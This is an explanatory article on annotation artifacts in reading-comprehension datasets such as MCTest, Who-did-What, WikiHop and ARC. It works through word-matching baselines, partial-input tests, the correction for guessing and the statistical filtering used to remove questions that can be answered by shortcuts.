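# Annotation artifacts in crowdsourced reading-comprehension datasets, and the statistical filtering used to remove them

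## How a reading test can be passed without reading

A reading-comprehension dataset is a collection of short texts (passages), with questions about them and the correct answers, that researchers use to train and test question-answering programs. *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster, 2021) surveys 60 English datasets. Researchers usually score a model (a program that has learned from examples) by its accuracy, which is the share of questions it answers correctly. A high score is supposed to mean that the model can understand what it reads.

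Paid online workers write many of the questions, and their habits can reveal the answers. They may make the right answer longer than the wrong ones, or copy a question's wording from one sentence of the passage. A model that picks up on such a habit can choose the right answer without the skill the question is meant to test, and its score then overstates its ability. Researchers call such a pattern an annotation artifact, where "annotation" means writing or labelling data by hand. Since 2016 they have tried to remove artifacts by statistical filtering, which uses the predictions of simple rules or trained models to decide which questions and wrong answers to keep in a dataset.

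### The formats and the people who write the questions

Three question formats matter here. A multiple-choice question comes with a list of options, often four, of which one is right; the wrong ones are called distractors. A fill-in-the-blank, or cloze, question is a sentence with a word or phrase missing. In the span format, the answer is a stretch of the passage, and the model has to mark where it starts and ends. *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards* (Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues, 2020) illustrates all three with one report of an American football game. The multiple-choice question asks which player had an injury and offers four names. The cloze question is a sentence about the Patriots' run of consecutive winning seasons, and the missing word is "9". The span question asks for the final score, and the model should mark "27-24" in the report.

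The format also determines how much a person has to invent. In Dzendzik and colleagues' table, programs generated the questions for all nine fill-in-the-blank datasets, which left little room for a writer's habits. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs over the internet, contributed to ten of the 18 multiple-choice datasets, starting with MCTest in 2013, and to most of the span datasets. Multiple-choice writers have the most to invent, because each question needs several wrong answers and the passage contains only the right one.

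For most of this period, Amazon Mechanical Turk was the usual place to find crowdworkers. A "requester" posted a task, and approved workers did it for a fixed payment. The site opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers signed up; Amazon scheduled it to close on September 30, 2026. Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that pay was typically low, though a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines.

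Paying workers per question rewards speed, even in one of the better-paid projects. For *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021), Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues admitted workers from the US, the UK and Canada who had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. In the basic task, workers read a passage and wrote two questions with four options each, which cost the researchers $1.75 per question. The researchers aimed for a wage of at least $15 an hour, which at that price allows seven minutes per question. A worker who finishes in half that time earns twice as much per hour, while spending extra minutes on a subtle distractor lowers the hourly wage. Nangia and colleagues warn that crowdsourcing platforms can reward fast work over careful, creative work.

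Some requesters test crowdworkers before accepting them. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) required applicants to answer four of five reading questions correctly and then write two trial questions. The researchers graded the trial questions partly on whether the wrong answer choices could look right to someone who had not read the passage carefully.

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 Mechanical Turk workers to write difficult four-option questions, collected 1,225 questions, and logged keystrokes and working time. They then looked for signs of mental shortcuts: copying from the passage word for word, reusing one construction ("what year did [event] happen?"), taking the answer from the first or last sentence, and typing the right answer before any distractor. Workers who relied heavily on shortcuts tended to write questions that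 shallow models solved more easily. Across workers, time and effort correlated only weakly with how easily such models solved the questions, and several of the other habits were better predictors. Piecework pay is therefore probably only part of the cause. Someone who has just read a passage and has to produce a question will use the most readily available sentence even when there is no hurry. *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020) makes a similar point: without firm guidance, people tend to write simple questions that a reader can answer from word clues.

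### Where the clue lies

The phrase "annotation artifact" became current through *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), which dealt with a neighbouring task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its definition carries over to reading tests: an artifact is a pattern that the way of writing a dataset leaves behind, and it gives away answers without the skill under test. It helps to sort artifacts by which parts of the item a model needs in order to use them. All of the invented examples below belong to one invented passage:

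> Ines carried a crate of eels to the pier, hoping to sell them in town. The ferry had broken down. Ines waited until dark, gave the eels to the harbour cat and walked home. The ferry ran again on 4 March.

Test-takers can sometimes pick the right answer from the options alone. Suppose the question is "Why did Ines go to the pier?" and the options are "to sing", "to swim", "to fly to the moon" and "to catch the ferry into town, where there might be buyers for the eels". The last option is easy to pick without seeing the question. The writer gave it detail because the right answer had to be defensible, whereas a distractor only has to be wrong. Length is therefore one clue, and absurdity is another, since flying to the moon is implausible. Tone can also be a clue, as when the right answer is measured and the distractors make sweeping claims with words like "everybody" and "always". So can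 a mismatch in kind, as when three options are fish and the fourth is a cat.

Even careful writers can produce absurd distractors. For *QASC* (2019), a set of science questions, one group of workers at first wrote the questions and answers, and a second group wrote the distractors. The second group did not share the first group's frame of mind, and its distractors strayed too far from the subject. Other clues are less reliable, and the simple rule of always choosing the longest option often fails. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) reports that this rule did about as well as guessing on the commonsense tests it covered. A trained model can still succeed by combining many faint clues, even if no single rule of thumb works.

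A test-taker who sees the question as well as the options has other clues. Suppose the question is "How did Ines feel when the ferry did not come?" and the options are "disappointed", "proud", "amused" and "grateful". The correct answer is "disappointed", which can be guessed without the passage because it would fit almost any text about a missing ferry.

When a model can answer from the passage and the options without the question, it is often because only the right answer occurs in the passage. If the question asks what the cat received and the options are "herring", "bread", "eels" and "cheese", a model can search the text for each word and choose the only one it finds, without seeing the question.

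Finally, the question and passage together can reveal the answer. This doesn't depend on answer options, so it also affects datasets whose answers are spans of the passage. For example, "Who waited until dark?" repeats the words of one sentence, and the answer is right next to them. "When did the ferry run again?" has only one possible answer because the passage contains only one date. Schlegel and colleagues found a real case in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions are meant to require facts from more than one passage. The question asks for the 2010 population of a city identified only by its distance and direction from a closed radar station. A careful reader would work out from one passage that the city is Smyrna, Georgia, and then look up its population in another. But "2010" appears in only one sentence of the ten passages supplied, and that sentence contains the answer.

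### Taking part of the item away

To measure how much such clues help, researchers use a partial-input test, in which they train or run a model with the passage, the question or both withheld. They compare its accuracy with chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, which is one divided by the number of options, or 25% with four. If the options contain no clues, a model without the question should have no basis for choosing among them, and its accuracy should be near chance.

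A model that sees only the options can use only the clues in them. Adding the question lets it also use the stock answers, and adding the passage instead lets it also use the word search. Comparing results from all three versions therefore shows roughly which kinds of clues a dataset contains. *Possible Stories* (2022) made this comparison for its own dataset and three others. Its dataset attaches several questions to each set of options to keep the options from giving away the answer, and a model needed both the question and the options to do well on it. In the other three, the options were informative both on their own and in combination with the passage. One of those three is RACE, a set of school exam questions by professional writers, so crowdworkers are not the only source of the problem.

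On their own dataset, Malaviya and colleagues measured 42.44% accuracy with the passage withheld and 59.49% with the question withheld, compared with 25% for random guessing. The second score is harder to interpret, although it is higher, because a model can do some reading without the question. If the passage supports one option and contradicts the other three, the model can find the right answer by checking each option against the text. Only a score with the passage withheld shows beyond doubt that the model answered without reading.

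Tests that withhold the question or the passage miss clues that depend on both. In the span format, these are the only inputs, so withholding either one removes part of the clue. To look for such clues, researchers build a baseline, a simple method whose score serves for comparison, that can do little except match words. For multiple choice, Malaviya and colleagues trained a baseline on features such as the share of an option's words that occur in the passage or question, and it scored 42.27%.

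The problem predates machine reading tests. College students scored well above chance on the reading section of the SAT, the American college admission test, when psychologists removed the passages, according to *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*. On another standard test, the Nelson-Denny, students without the passages got 44–47% right where chance was 20%, as Lee, Godwin and Drieghe (2024) report in *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading*. Students use general knowledge, which is not an artifact of how the questions were written, and they also reason. When Powers and Wilson (1993) questioned students for *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, the students mostly described looking for answers consistent with the other questions in the set, or working out the missing passage's theme from all the questions and options.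 A model that sees one question at a time cannot do either, but it may well have general knowledge, and a score above chance without the passage reflects both that knowledge and true artifacts.

Models do not always score above chance without the passage. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) measured a model's accuracy as it received more of the passage. With none of the passage, the model scored above chance on the written datasets but at chance on a dataset of spoken passages. On the written datasets, accuracy then rose roughly in a straight line. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, however, because it shows only that the model tested found no clue, and a stronger model might find one.

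### From accuracy to the share given away

Raw accuracies are awkward to compare, because a blind guesser already gets a quarter of four-option questions right and half of two-option ones. A small calculation removes the lucky guesses. Write *a* for the accuracy in a partial-input test and *c* for the chance level. Suppose that every question is one of two things: fully given away, so that the model always gets it right, or free of clues, so that the model guesses blindly. Let *s* be the share given away. The model scores on all of those, and on a fraction *c* of the rest:

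a = s + (1 − s)c

Subtracting *c* from both sides leaves a − c = s(1 − c), and therefore

s = (a − c)/(1 − c)

With an accuracy of 55% and four options, s = (0.55 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.40. Out of 100 questions, 40 are given away, and the model guesses on the other 60 and gets 15 right. In the results of Malaviya and colleagues, an accuracy of 42.44% without the passage means that about 23% of questions are given away, and 59.49% without the question means about 46%. The Nelson-Denny scores come out at 30–34%, higher than the same raw accuracies would give with four options.

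Examiners have long used the same arithmetic to score people's tests, calling it "correction for guessing". Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the corrected score as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options per question. For the example above, that is 55 − 45/3 = 40. If every question is answered, dividing the corrected score by the number of questions gives *s*.

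Frary calls the name "correction for guessing" a misnomer and the view of guessing behind the correction simplistic, and the objection applies to datasets too. An examinee can know something about a question without knowing its answer. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, an old review from the testing organisation ETS, lists partial knowledge and the ability to eliminate options among the things that weaken the mathematical model. Frary works through a case with 15 four-option questions in which the examinee knows no answer but can rule out one option each time. Guessing among the remaining three yields five right answers on average, for a corrected score of 1⅔, or 11% of 15.

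An absurd distractor narrows the options without settling the answer. The 55% from before could mean that 40 questions in 100 are given away and 60 are clean, or that ten are given away and each of the other 90 has two absurd distractors, because the model would then get the ten plus half of the 90. Removing 40 questions would fix the dataset in the first case, but in the second almost every question needs new distractors. The formula can also make *s* too low if clues in some questions point to the wrong option, because the model does worse than chance on those. *s* is best read as the number of giveaways that would produce the observed accuracy if there were no half-clues, not as a count of bad questions.

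The correction for guessing hardly matters in the span format. A 100-word passage contains 5,050 possible spans, so blind guessing almost never succeeds and *s* nearly equals *a*. But partial clues matter even more in this format, because a question that begins with "when" can narrow thousands of spans to two or three dates.

Statistical filtering uses the same kind of prediction to revise the dataset itself. One family of methods removes questions that a chosen rule or model can answer by a shortcut. The other keeps the questions but replaces distractors (wrong options) that a model can easily tell from the right answer with ones that are harder for it to distinguish.

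## 2013: the rules MCTest gave its writers, and what word matching still scored

Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013), three researchers at Microsoft, wanted *MCTest* to be a reading test that a program could pass only by understanding a story. Three years before statistical filtering began, they tried to keep clues out at the writing stage by giving crowdworkers rules and having a program enforce some of them. The stories had to be fiction, so that the answers would be in the story rather than an encyclopedia, and the vocabulary was limited to words a seven-year-old would know. They chose crowdworkers over teachers or existing exams because the stories would be varied and free of copyright, and the researchers could order more at any time.

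MCTest collected its stories in two batches, MC160 with 160 stories and MC500 with 500. Each story has four questions with four options each, for a total of 640 questions in the first batch and 2,000 in the second.

### What the workers had to write

The job was open to Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had done 100 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 95%. For $2.50, a worker wrote a story of 150 to 300 words on any subject fit for a young child, then four questions with four answer options each. The median worker took 22 minutes, which works out to $6.82 an hour, about the usual rate for writing tasks on the site. Workers seem to have liked the job, since the most frequent content word in their comments was "fun". Each worker could write at most eight stories, later five, which also limited how much of the dataset could reflect one person's habits.

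Two of the instructions dealt with shortcuts. Wrong options had to be "reasonable" and include words from the story. Richardson and colleagues wanted to stop programs from answering by word search, which would work on a question about a dog's name if only one of the four names appeared in the story. At least two of the four questions also had to require more than one sentence of the story to answer. The researchers hoped this would defeat simple word matching and force a program to make some inferences.

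Workers had to mark each MCTest question "one" or "multiple", for the number of sentences needed to answer it. The software rejected any story with fewer than two questions marked "multiple", but it could not check whether the marks were correct. It checked vocabulary more strictly, comparing every word with a list of about 8,000 and showing unlisted words in red.

For MC160, the researchers read every story with its questions and corrected the mistakes, most of them grammatical. About two thirds of the stories needed correcting. That was too much work for a larger set, so for MC500 they admitted only workers who scored at least 80% on a test that asked them to judge the grammar of 20 sentences. In a trial, they collected 30 stories from workers who had passed the test and 30 from workers who had not taken it, then graded ten from each group without knowing which was which. The average grade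 was 4.3 out of 5 for screened workers and 3.2 for unscreened workers. The test also made the stories more varied, since 30% of those from screened workers were about animals, compared with 73% of those from unscreened workers.

Ten more workers then read each MC500 story and answered its questions. Each worker was paid 15 cents per story, which brought the price of a story to $4.00. The researchers looked at the 29 questions that at least five of the ten workers got wrong or called unclear, and repaired 21 of them, sometimes by changing the story.

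### A check on where the options come from

Asking for distractors with words from the story had evidently not been enough. After correcting MC160 by hand, the researchers turned the request into an automatic check that each MC500 story had to pass before the worker could submit it. The four options had to differ, and if the right answer appeared in the story, at least two distractors had to appear there too. The researchers allowed right answers that were absent from the story for questions like "How many candies did Susan eat?", where the reader may have to add up a total that the story never states.

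Many options are phrases, so the program needed a rule for when an option "appears" in the story. It ignored word endings and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and counted an option as appearing if the story contained at least half of its remaining words, rounded down. An option with two or three remaining words therefore needed one match, and an option with four needed two. Half of one rounds down to zero, so the rule as published counts every one-word option as appearing, even a dog's name that the story never mentions. The check would then pass the kind of question that prompted it. The program may have handled single words more sensibly, and the reasoning below assumes that it did. Workers who thought the program was wrong could bypass it by adding a special term to their answer.

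Suppose a model uses only which options appear in the story, and picks one of those at random. Without the check, the right answer may be the only option that appears, in which case the model is certain to pick it. With the check, at least two distractors appear as well, so when the right answer is in the story, the model has at most a one in three chance of picking it, not much above the 25% chance from blind guessing.

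The rule puts no condition on the distractors when the right answer is absent from the story. A model that chooses only among options that appear in the story will then always be wrong. If the writer takes all three distractors from the story, a model can find the right answer by choosing the only option that is absent. It cannot rely on this method, because when the right answer and two distractors come from the story, the only absent option may be the third distractor.

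If only one or two options appear in the story, however, the right answer must be among the others, because the check would have rejected the question if the right answer had been one of those that appear. For example, if Susan ate two candies before lunch and three after it, the options for how many she ate in total might be "two", "three", "five" and "nine". A model that has learned the pattern can rule out "two" and "three" without adding, which leaves it an even chance of guessing "five".

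The check also doesn't test whether an option is the right kind of answer. One MC500 story, which the researchers picked at random to illustrate their paper, is about James the Turtle, who keeps getting into trouble. The first question asks for the name of the troublemaking turtle, and the options are Fries, Pudding, James and Jane. All four words occur in the story, so the question passes, and a model that looks only for words from the story has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. But anyone who sees the question can rule out the two foods and have a 50% chance without reading the story.

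The story and the rules limited the worker's choices here. Only two characters, James and Jane, have names, and the check called for two distractors from the story, so at least one distractor could not be a character's name unless the worker added a character to the story. A reader without the story would have found an invented name like "Jack" harder to rule out than "Pudding", but a program that searches the story for each option could have ruled it out more easily. A writer often cannot block both shortcuts in a 200-word story.

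### Two baselines that only match words

To find out how far a program could get without understanding, Richardson and colleagues wrote two baselines that do nothing but match and count words. The sliding-window baseline puts the words of the question and one option into a set, then looks for the stretch of the story that matches this set best. Rare words count for more than common ones. If Count(*w*) is the number of times that word *w* occurs in the story, its weight is

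IC(w) = log(1 + 1/Count(w))

With natural logarithms, a word that occurs once has a weight of 0.69 and a word that occurs eight times has a weight of 0.12. Let *S* be the set of different words in the question and option *i*, and |*S*| their number. The program slides a window of |*S*| words along the story, adds up the weights of the words in the window that belong to *S*, and keeps the highest total:

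sw(i) = the maximum, over all windows, of the sum of IC(w) for each word w in the window that belongs to S

This misses connections between words that are far apart, so the second baseline measures distance. It takes the question words that occur in the story and the option words that occur in the story, leaving out stop words and any option word that is also in the question. It then finds the closest pair, one word from each group, and divides the number of steps between them by the length of the story:

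d(i) = (steps between the closest pair) / (|P| − 1)

Here |*P*| is the number of words in the story, and neighbouring words are one step apart. If either group is empty, d(i) is 1, the worst possible value. The combined baseline chooses the option with the highest value of sw(i) − d(i).

For example, the second question about James asks what he pulled off the shelves in the grocery store, and the options are "pudding", "fries", "food" and "splinters". The question has 11 different words, so a one-word option makes the window 12 words long. For "pudding", the best window is "to the grocery store and pulled all the pudding off the shelves". Five of its matching words (grocery, store, pudding, off, shelves) occur only once in the story and add 0.69 each. "The" matches three times at 0.12, for a total of 3.82. "Pulled" adds nothing, because the question has "pull" and the program matches only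 identical word forms. The other three options have the same best window but do not appear in it, so each gets 3.13.

The distance score widens the lead of "pudding". The word is three steps from "shelves" in a story of 166 words, so d = 3/165, or 0.02. The distance is 0.07 for "food" and 0.11 for "fries". "Splinters" gets the maximum of 1 because the story has only the singular. The final scores are 3.80 for "pudding", 3.06 for "food", 3.02 for "fries" and 2.13 for "splinters". The program chooses the correct answer without using the meaning of any word.

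The third question asks where James went after the grocery store. Finding the answer, "a fast food restaurant", requires two consecutive sentences, one that puts him in the store and one in which he walks to the restaurant. No window is long enough to cover both places. Every option gets its highest total from the words around "went to the grocery store", and the totals are almost equal, at 2.76 for the restaurant and 2.75 for "his deck", "his freezer" and "his room". The restaurant scores higher only because a longer option gets a longer window. The distance score then changes the choice to the wrong answer, "his room", because "James" happens to occur three words after "room" in a later scene.

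The researchers later called this use of the closest pair a mistake. According to their results page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, the baseline should find the nearest option word for each question word and average those distances. With the average, the baseline picks the restaurant by 2.63 to 2.51, so word counting can answer even a question that depends on two sentences.

### What the baselines scored

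The researchers set aside 60 stories from MC160 and 150 from MC500 as test sets. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. The human figures are for all the stories after correction.

| | MC160 | MC500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 |
| Sliding window alone | 55.83 | 51.50 |
| Sliding window and distance | 66.25 | 56.67 |
| – questions marked "one" sentence | 75.89 | 57.35 |
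| – questions marked "multiple" | 57.81 | 56.10 |
| Human raters | 97.7 | 96.9 |

After the correction for guessing, the combined baseline scored 55% on MC160 and 42% on MC500. The program takes the whole story as input, so these are not partial-input scores, but it treats the story as an ordered list of words, without using grammar or meaning. It still beat a program built to judge whether a text implies a given statement, which scored 59.79% and 53.52% before the correction.

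The rule about multiple sentences hindered word matching much less than its designers had hoped. On the MC160 test set, word matching scored 18 points lower on questions marked "multiple", but that set has only 240 questions. The difference was less than one point on the other 400 questions of MC160 and slightly more than one point on the MC500 test set.

Part of the reason may be that the marks are unreliable. They record only the question writer's opinion, according to the notes that Richardson and colleagues distribute with the data. Wang, Bansal and colleagues inspected the marks for *Machine Comprehension with Syntax, Frames, and Semantics* and found that some were wrong. Even when a question does need two sentences, the right option's words may still be closer to the question's words than any distractor's are.

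These scores depend on the version of the baseline, so anyone quoting them should name the version. The results page lists 68.02% on MC160 and 59.93% on MC500 for the combined baseline, after the change to average distances, a better weighting of the two parts and a new treatment of ties. If three options tie and one is right, the program now gets a third of a point instead of choosing at random. Reimplementations can differ much more. Liu and Lee (2020), in *Unsupervised Multiple Choices Question Answering*, reported 42.8% for their version of the sliding window on the MC500 test set, almost nine points below the original sliding window.

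Word matching scored much lower on exam questions by professional writers. *RACE* (2017) reports that the sliding window alone scored 51.5% on MCTest and 32.2% on the school exams of RACE, or 35% and 10% after correction for guessing. *DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the combined baseline scored 44.6%, or 17% after correction, on English exam questions about dialogues, with three options per question. Professional writing may not be the only reason for the lower scores, since these exams are for teenagers and students, and only 16% of the right answers in DREAM are phrases that occur in the dialogue.

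### How much of the drop the check explains

Word matching scored almost ten points lower on MC500 than on MC160. Richardson and colleagues wrote the baselines without looking at any MC500 story, so they could test on all 2,000 of its questions, and the combined baseline scored 57.75%. A small test set therefore does not explain the drop. *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test* (Smith, Greco and colleagues, 2015) attributes the greater difficulty of MC500 to how its creators designed and corrected it, particularly the condition on distractors.

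The distance baseline's results offer some support for this explanation. The baseline includes the word search, because it gives an option the worst possible score when none of the option's words are in the story. This penalty eliminates all three distractors when only the right answer appears in the story, but at most one when two distractors have to appear as well. If the check worked as intended, the distance score should therefore help less on MC500, and it did. Adding it to the sliding window gained ten points on the MC160 test set and five on the MC500 test set. The sliding window alone lost only four points from MC160 to MC500.

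But the check was one change among several. The MC500 writers had passed a grammar test, and better writers may also write subtler questions. They no longer saw a sample story, because the researchers feared that workers would imitate its questions. They got 15 random nouns as inspiration and used about four on average. The researchers had corrected all of MC160 by hand but only a small part of MC500. They had also tuned the baselines on MC160 stories, which gives the baselines a small advantage on that set. Human raters also did slightly worse on MC500, although that difference could be due to chance.

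Any of these changes could have made word matching harder, and the scores cannot separate their effects. The researchers had already evaluated the grammar test by collecting one batch of stories with it and one without. Doing the same for the check, with both batches from the same pool of workers, would have shown what the check contributed.

### Later attempts at word matching

Smith and colleagues tested how much higher word matching could score. Their program adds up the scores from windows of every size from two to thirty words, and also counts matches over the whole story. It reduces words to their stems, so that "pull" matches "pulled". For some kinds of question, it replaces words like "she" with the character's name. It scored 72.19% on MC160 and 62.67% on MC500, compared with 68.02% and 59.93% for the revised baseline. Adding the program for judging implications raised the scores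 to 74.27% and 65.96%.

Most of this still amounts to counting words, and the improvements were smaller on MC500. On Smith and colleagues' development stories, the extra windows raised the score by about three points in MC160 and half a point in MC500. The combined program did worst on questions with a negative, such as what a character did not eat, and got only 34% of the 29 in the MC500 test set right. Word matching gives higher scores to options that the story mentions, but the answer to a negative question is often the option it doesn't mention. Smith and colleagues note that some of these questions can be answered trivially by choosing the option that is absent from the story. They reversed the word scores for negative questions, but this raised accuracy on the development stories by less than one point.

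Wang and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by taking word matching away. Their system combined the two baselines with an analysis of grammar and of who did what to whom, and it scored 69.94% on the MC500 test set. On its development stories it scored 69.87%, and without the word-overlap and distance features it scored 54.19%. When they removed the grammatical analysis and kept everything else, accuracy fell by only about two points. They concluded that surface similarity is enough to answer a large portion of MCTest. (The best entry on the MCTest results page, a neural system from 2016, is only a point higher, at 71.00%.)

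A program that matches words can be right by luck, so a human judgement of what the questions require is helpful. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018), Sugawara, Inui and colleagues read 60 MCTest questions and noted the least demanding skill that would answer each one. They had first used simple rules to divide the questions into easy and hard, then taken 30 of each. Matching words was enough for 17 of the easy questions and 14 of the hard ones, or about half of MCTest when weighted by the sizes of the two groups. With only 60 questions, the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, but the estimate fits the baselines' scores.

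### Two proposals for harder questions

Richardson and colleagues hoped to collect more stories if other researchers used MCTest, and they proposed two ways to keep the questions hard. The first was to run existing question-answering systems while a worker is still writing, and to require another question if a system answers the first one too easily. The check on distractors already worked this way, but it tested for only one shortcut, which the researchers had thought of in advance. A question-answering system would catch any shortcut it happened to use. The writer of the pudding question would have had to replace it, because the baseline answers it correctly. As systems improved, each new dataset would become harder, but human readers would still have to be able to answer the questions. Other researchers built datasets in a similar way around 2020.

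The second proposal was to time the raters and remove questions that people answer too quickly. This would have taken almost no extra work, as ten people were already answering every question in MC500. The researchers thought that such questions might be easy for machines too, but they also expected cases where a person answers at once and a machine fails, or the reverse. They planned to study those cases for ideas on building better systems.

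## 2016 to 2018: removing the questions that simple rules can solve

Richardson and colleagues had proposed rejecting a question if an existing system answered it too easily. From 2016, other researchers applied the idea to questions that already existed. They collected far more than they needed, ran simple programs on them, and deleted many that the programs answered correctly. Deleting questions wastes money if people are paid to write them, so researchers in the early cases generated the questions automatically from existing text.

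Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, took passages from unpublished novels and asked for the last word. They ran four language models, which estimate how likely each word is to come next, and dropped every passage whose last word received a probability of at least 0.00175 from any of the four. They kept a remaining passage only if two people in a row guessed the word from the whole passage and up to ten others failed to guess it from the last sentence alone. About one passage in 25 passed these human tests, and no language model the researchers tried on the resulting dataset scored above 1%. Because LAMBADA has no answer options, the filter could not use chance accuracy as a stopping point.

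### Questions from pairs of news articles

Two months later, *Who did What* (Onishi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) presented a multiple-choice cloze dataset with a filter that did aim to reduce the accuracy of simple rules to chance. The questions were generated by a program, not written by crowdworkers. The program took the first sentence of a newswire article and deleted one person's name along with any description attached to it, so "Apple founder Steve Jobs" would be deleted whole. It then searched for a different article on the same events, published within two weeks of the first, to serve as the passage. The options were the people named in the passage, except those already named in the question, and the program kept only questions with two to five options.

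To guard against word matching, the program also rejected a passage if any sentence shared more than 78% of its words with the question, or repeated the five words directly before or after the blank.

In one question, the manager of Tottenham, a London football club, hints that he will let someone leave if "the Bulgaria striker" makes it clear he is unhappy. The options are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov, and the answer is Berbatov. The published excerpt of the passage, a match report, never mentions Bulgaria but does mention reports linking Berbatov with a move.

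The dataset had strong patterns even though people didn't write its questions. The person named most often in the passage was the right answer to 61% of the questions, and the person named first was the right answer to 60%. Random guessing would have scored 32%, because many questions have only two options. Journalists tend to name the main person early and often. The search probably added to this effect, because its query included the deleted name and so favoured articles that mention that person many times.

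### Holding four baselines to chance

Onishi and colleagues removed questions until four baselines scored about as well as random guessing, a method they called baseline suppression. Two of the baselines use only the passage. One chooses the first person named, and the other chooses the person named most often. The other two ignore the passage and rely on word counts from the news archive. One uses counts of sequences of up to five words to find the name that best fits the blank, and the other chooses the most common surname. Onishi (2020) later explained in *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* that learning systems easily picked up such tricks from the questions.

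| Baseline | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First person named | 60 | 32 |
| Most frequent person | 61 | 33 |
| Best fit for the blank | 53 | 33 |
| Most common surname | 43 | 32 |
| Random guessing | 32 | 32 |

The researchers wanted to reach chance while losing as few questions as possible. They first grouped the questions by which baselines solved them. Four baselines give 16 groups, from the questions that all four solve to those that none solves. Write |T(C)| for the number of questions in group *C*, and α(C) for its keeping rate, the share of the group that stays in the dataset. The number of questions kept is

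N = the sum of α(C)|T(C)| over all groups

The method looks for the keeping rates that make *N* as large as possible, on the condition that for each baseline

(the sum of α(C)|T(C)| over the groups that this baseline solves) / N ≤ k

Here *k* is the highest accuracy allowed, which the researchers set to chance level. Once they knew the rates, they randomly chose which questions in each group to keep.

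A small example shows where the cuts fall. Suppose there are 100 questions with three options each and two baselines, A and B, and *k* is 1/3. Both baselines solve 30 of the questions, A alone solves another 20, B alone solves another 20, and neither solves the last 30. Each baseline therefore starts at 50%. A question that both solve counts against both limits, while a question that only A solves counts against one, so it is cheapest to cut from the 30 that both solve. If *x* of those stay, along with all the other questions, each baseline gets x + 20 right out of x + 70:

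(x + 20)/(x + 70) = 1/3

The solution is x = 5. The dataset keeps 75 questions, and each baseline scores 25 out of 75. Deleting the 40 questions that only one baseline solves would leave only 45 questions, including 15 of the 30 that both solve.

In Who-did-What, suppression removed 49.9% of the questions. Lowering the strongest baseline, most-frequent-person, from 61% to 33% would alone have removed about 42% of the questions. Suppressing the other three baselines added only about eight percentage points, presumably because the baselines solve many of the same questions.

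### Scores on the remaining questions

After the filtering, two annotators could still answer 84 of 100 sampled questions correctly, and Onishi and colleagues attributed most of the errors to mistakes by the software that found names and analysed sentences. Neural readers, which learn from examples to answer questions about a passage, did worse than on an earlier set of cloze questions from CNN news.

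| Reader | CNN (%) | Who-did-What (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive Reader | 63 | 53 |
| Attention Sum Reader | 70 | 57 |
| Stanford Reader | 73 | 64 |
| Gated-Attention Reader | 74 | 57 |

The lower scores are weak evidence that suppression made the questions harder. The CNN questions come from summaries of the passage itself, so they are probably easier to match with it regardless of suppression, and the researchers did not report the readers' scores on Who-did-What before suppression. The change in ranking is more informative, as the Gated-Attention Reader went from first place to seven points behind the Stanford Reader. Both it and the Attention Sum Reader directly use how often a name occurs in the passage, and Onishi and colleagues suggest that their scores fell more because suppression had made frequency useless as a clue.

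The deleted questions still had some value for training. The researchers also released a training set with weaker suppression, which had 185,978 questions instead of 127,786. All four readers scored one to three points higher on the same test questions after training on this larger set.

Suppression did little to remove shortcuts it did not target. The combined word-matching baseline from MCTest scored 51% on the suppressed data, or 28% after correction for guessing. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018), Kaushik and Lipton found that a neural reader reached 52.2% without seeing the question. Onishi points out that a dataset's creators can set its difficulty by choosing different baselines.

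The method limits each listed baseline separately, so its guarantee does not cover combinations of them. In the example with 75 questions, suppose that A and B choose different people on all 30 questions that neither solves. They then agree only on the five questions that both solve. In the 70 cases where they disagree, the third person is right 30 times, and A's and B's choices are right 20 times each. A model that learned to choose the third person when A and B disagree, and their shared answer when they agree, would score 35 out of 75, or 47%, even though each baseline alone is at chance.

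Filtering can remove a far larger share of a dataset than it did for Who-did-What. Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, built WikiHop, whose questions come with several Wikipedia articles each. They noticed that some articles predicted the answer regardless of the question. If the article on London was included, for example, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom. A baseline that used only such pairings scored 74.6%. The researchers deleted every question containing an article and an option that had occurred together as article and correct answer more than 20 times. That cut the training set from 527,773 questions to 43,738, but the baseline still scored 36.7%, about three times the accuracy of random guessing. It fell below chance, to 7.4%, only on a second version of the dataset, in which random placeholders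 replaced the names of the options.

### Keeping only what two solvers got wrong

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) applied a stricter rule to ARC, a collection of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school exams for pupils aged about 8 to 13. A question entered ARC's Challenge Set only if two simple solvers both got it wrong. The questions have no passages, so ARC is not strictly a reading test, but researchers often turn it into one by retrieving sentences for a model to read.

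One solver relies on retrieval. It combines the question with each option in turn, searches about 50 billion words of web text, and chooses the option with the best-matching sentence. The other relies on how often words occur together. For a phrase *x* from the question and a phrase *y* from an option, it calculates their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y)) ]

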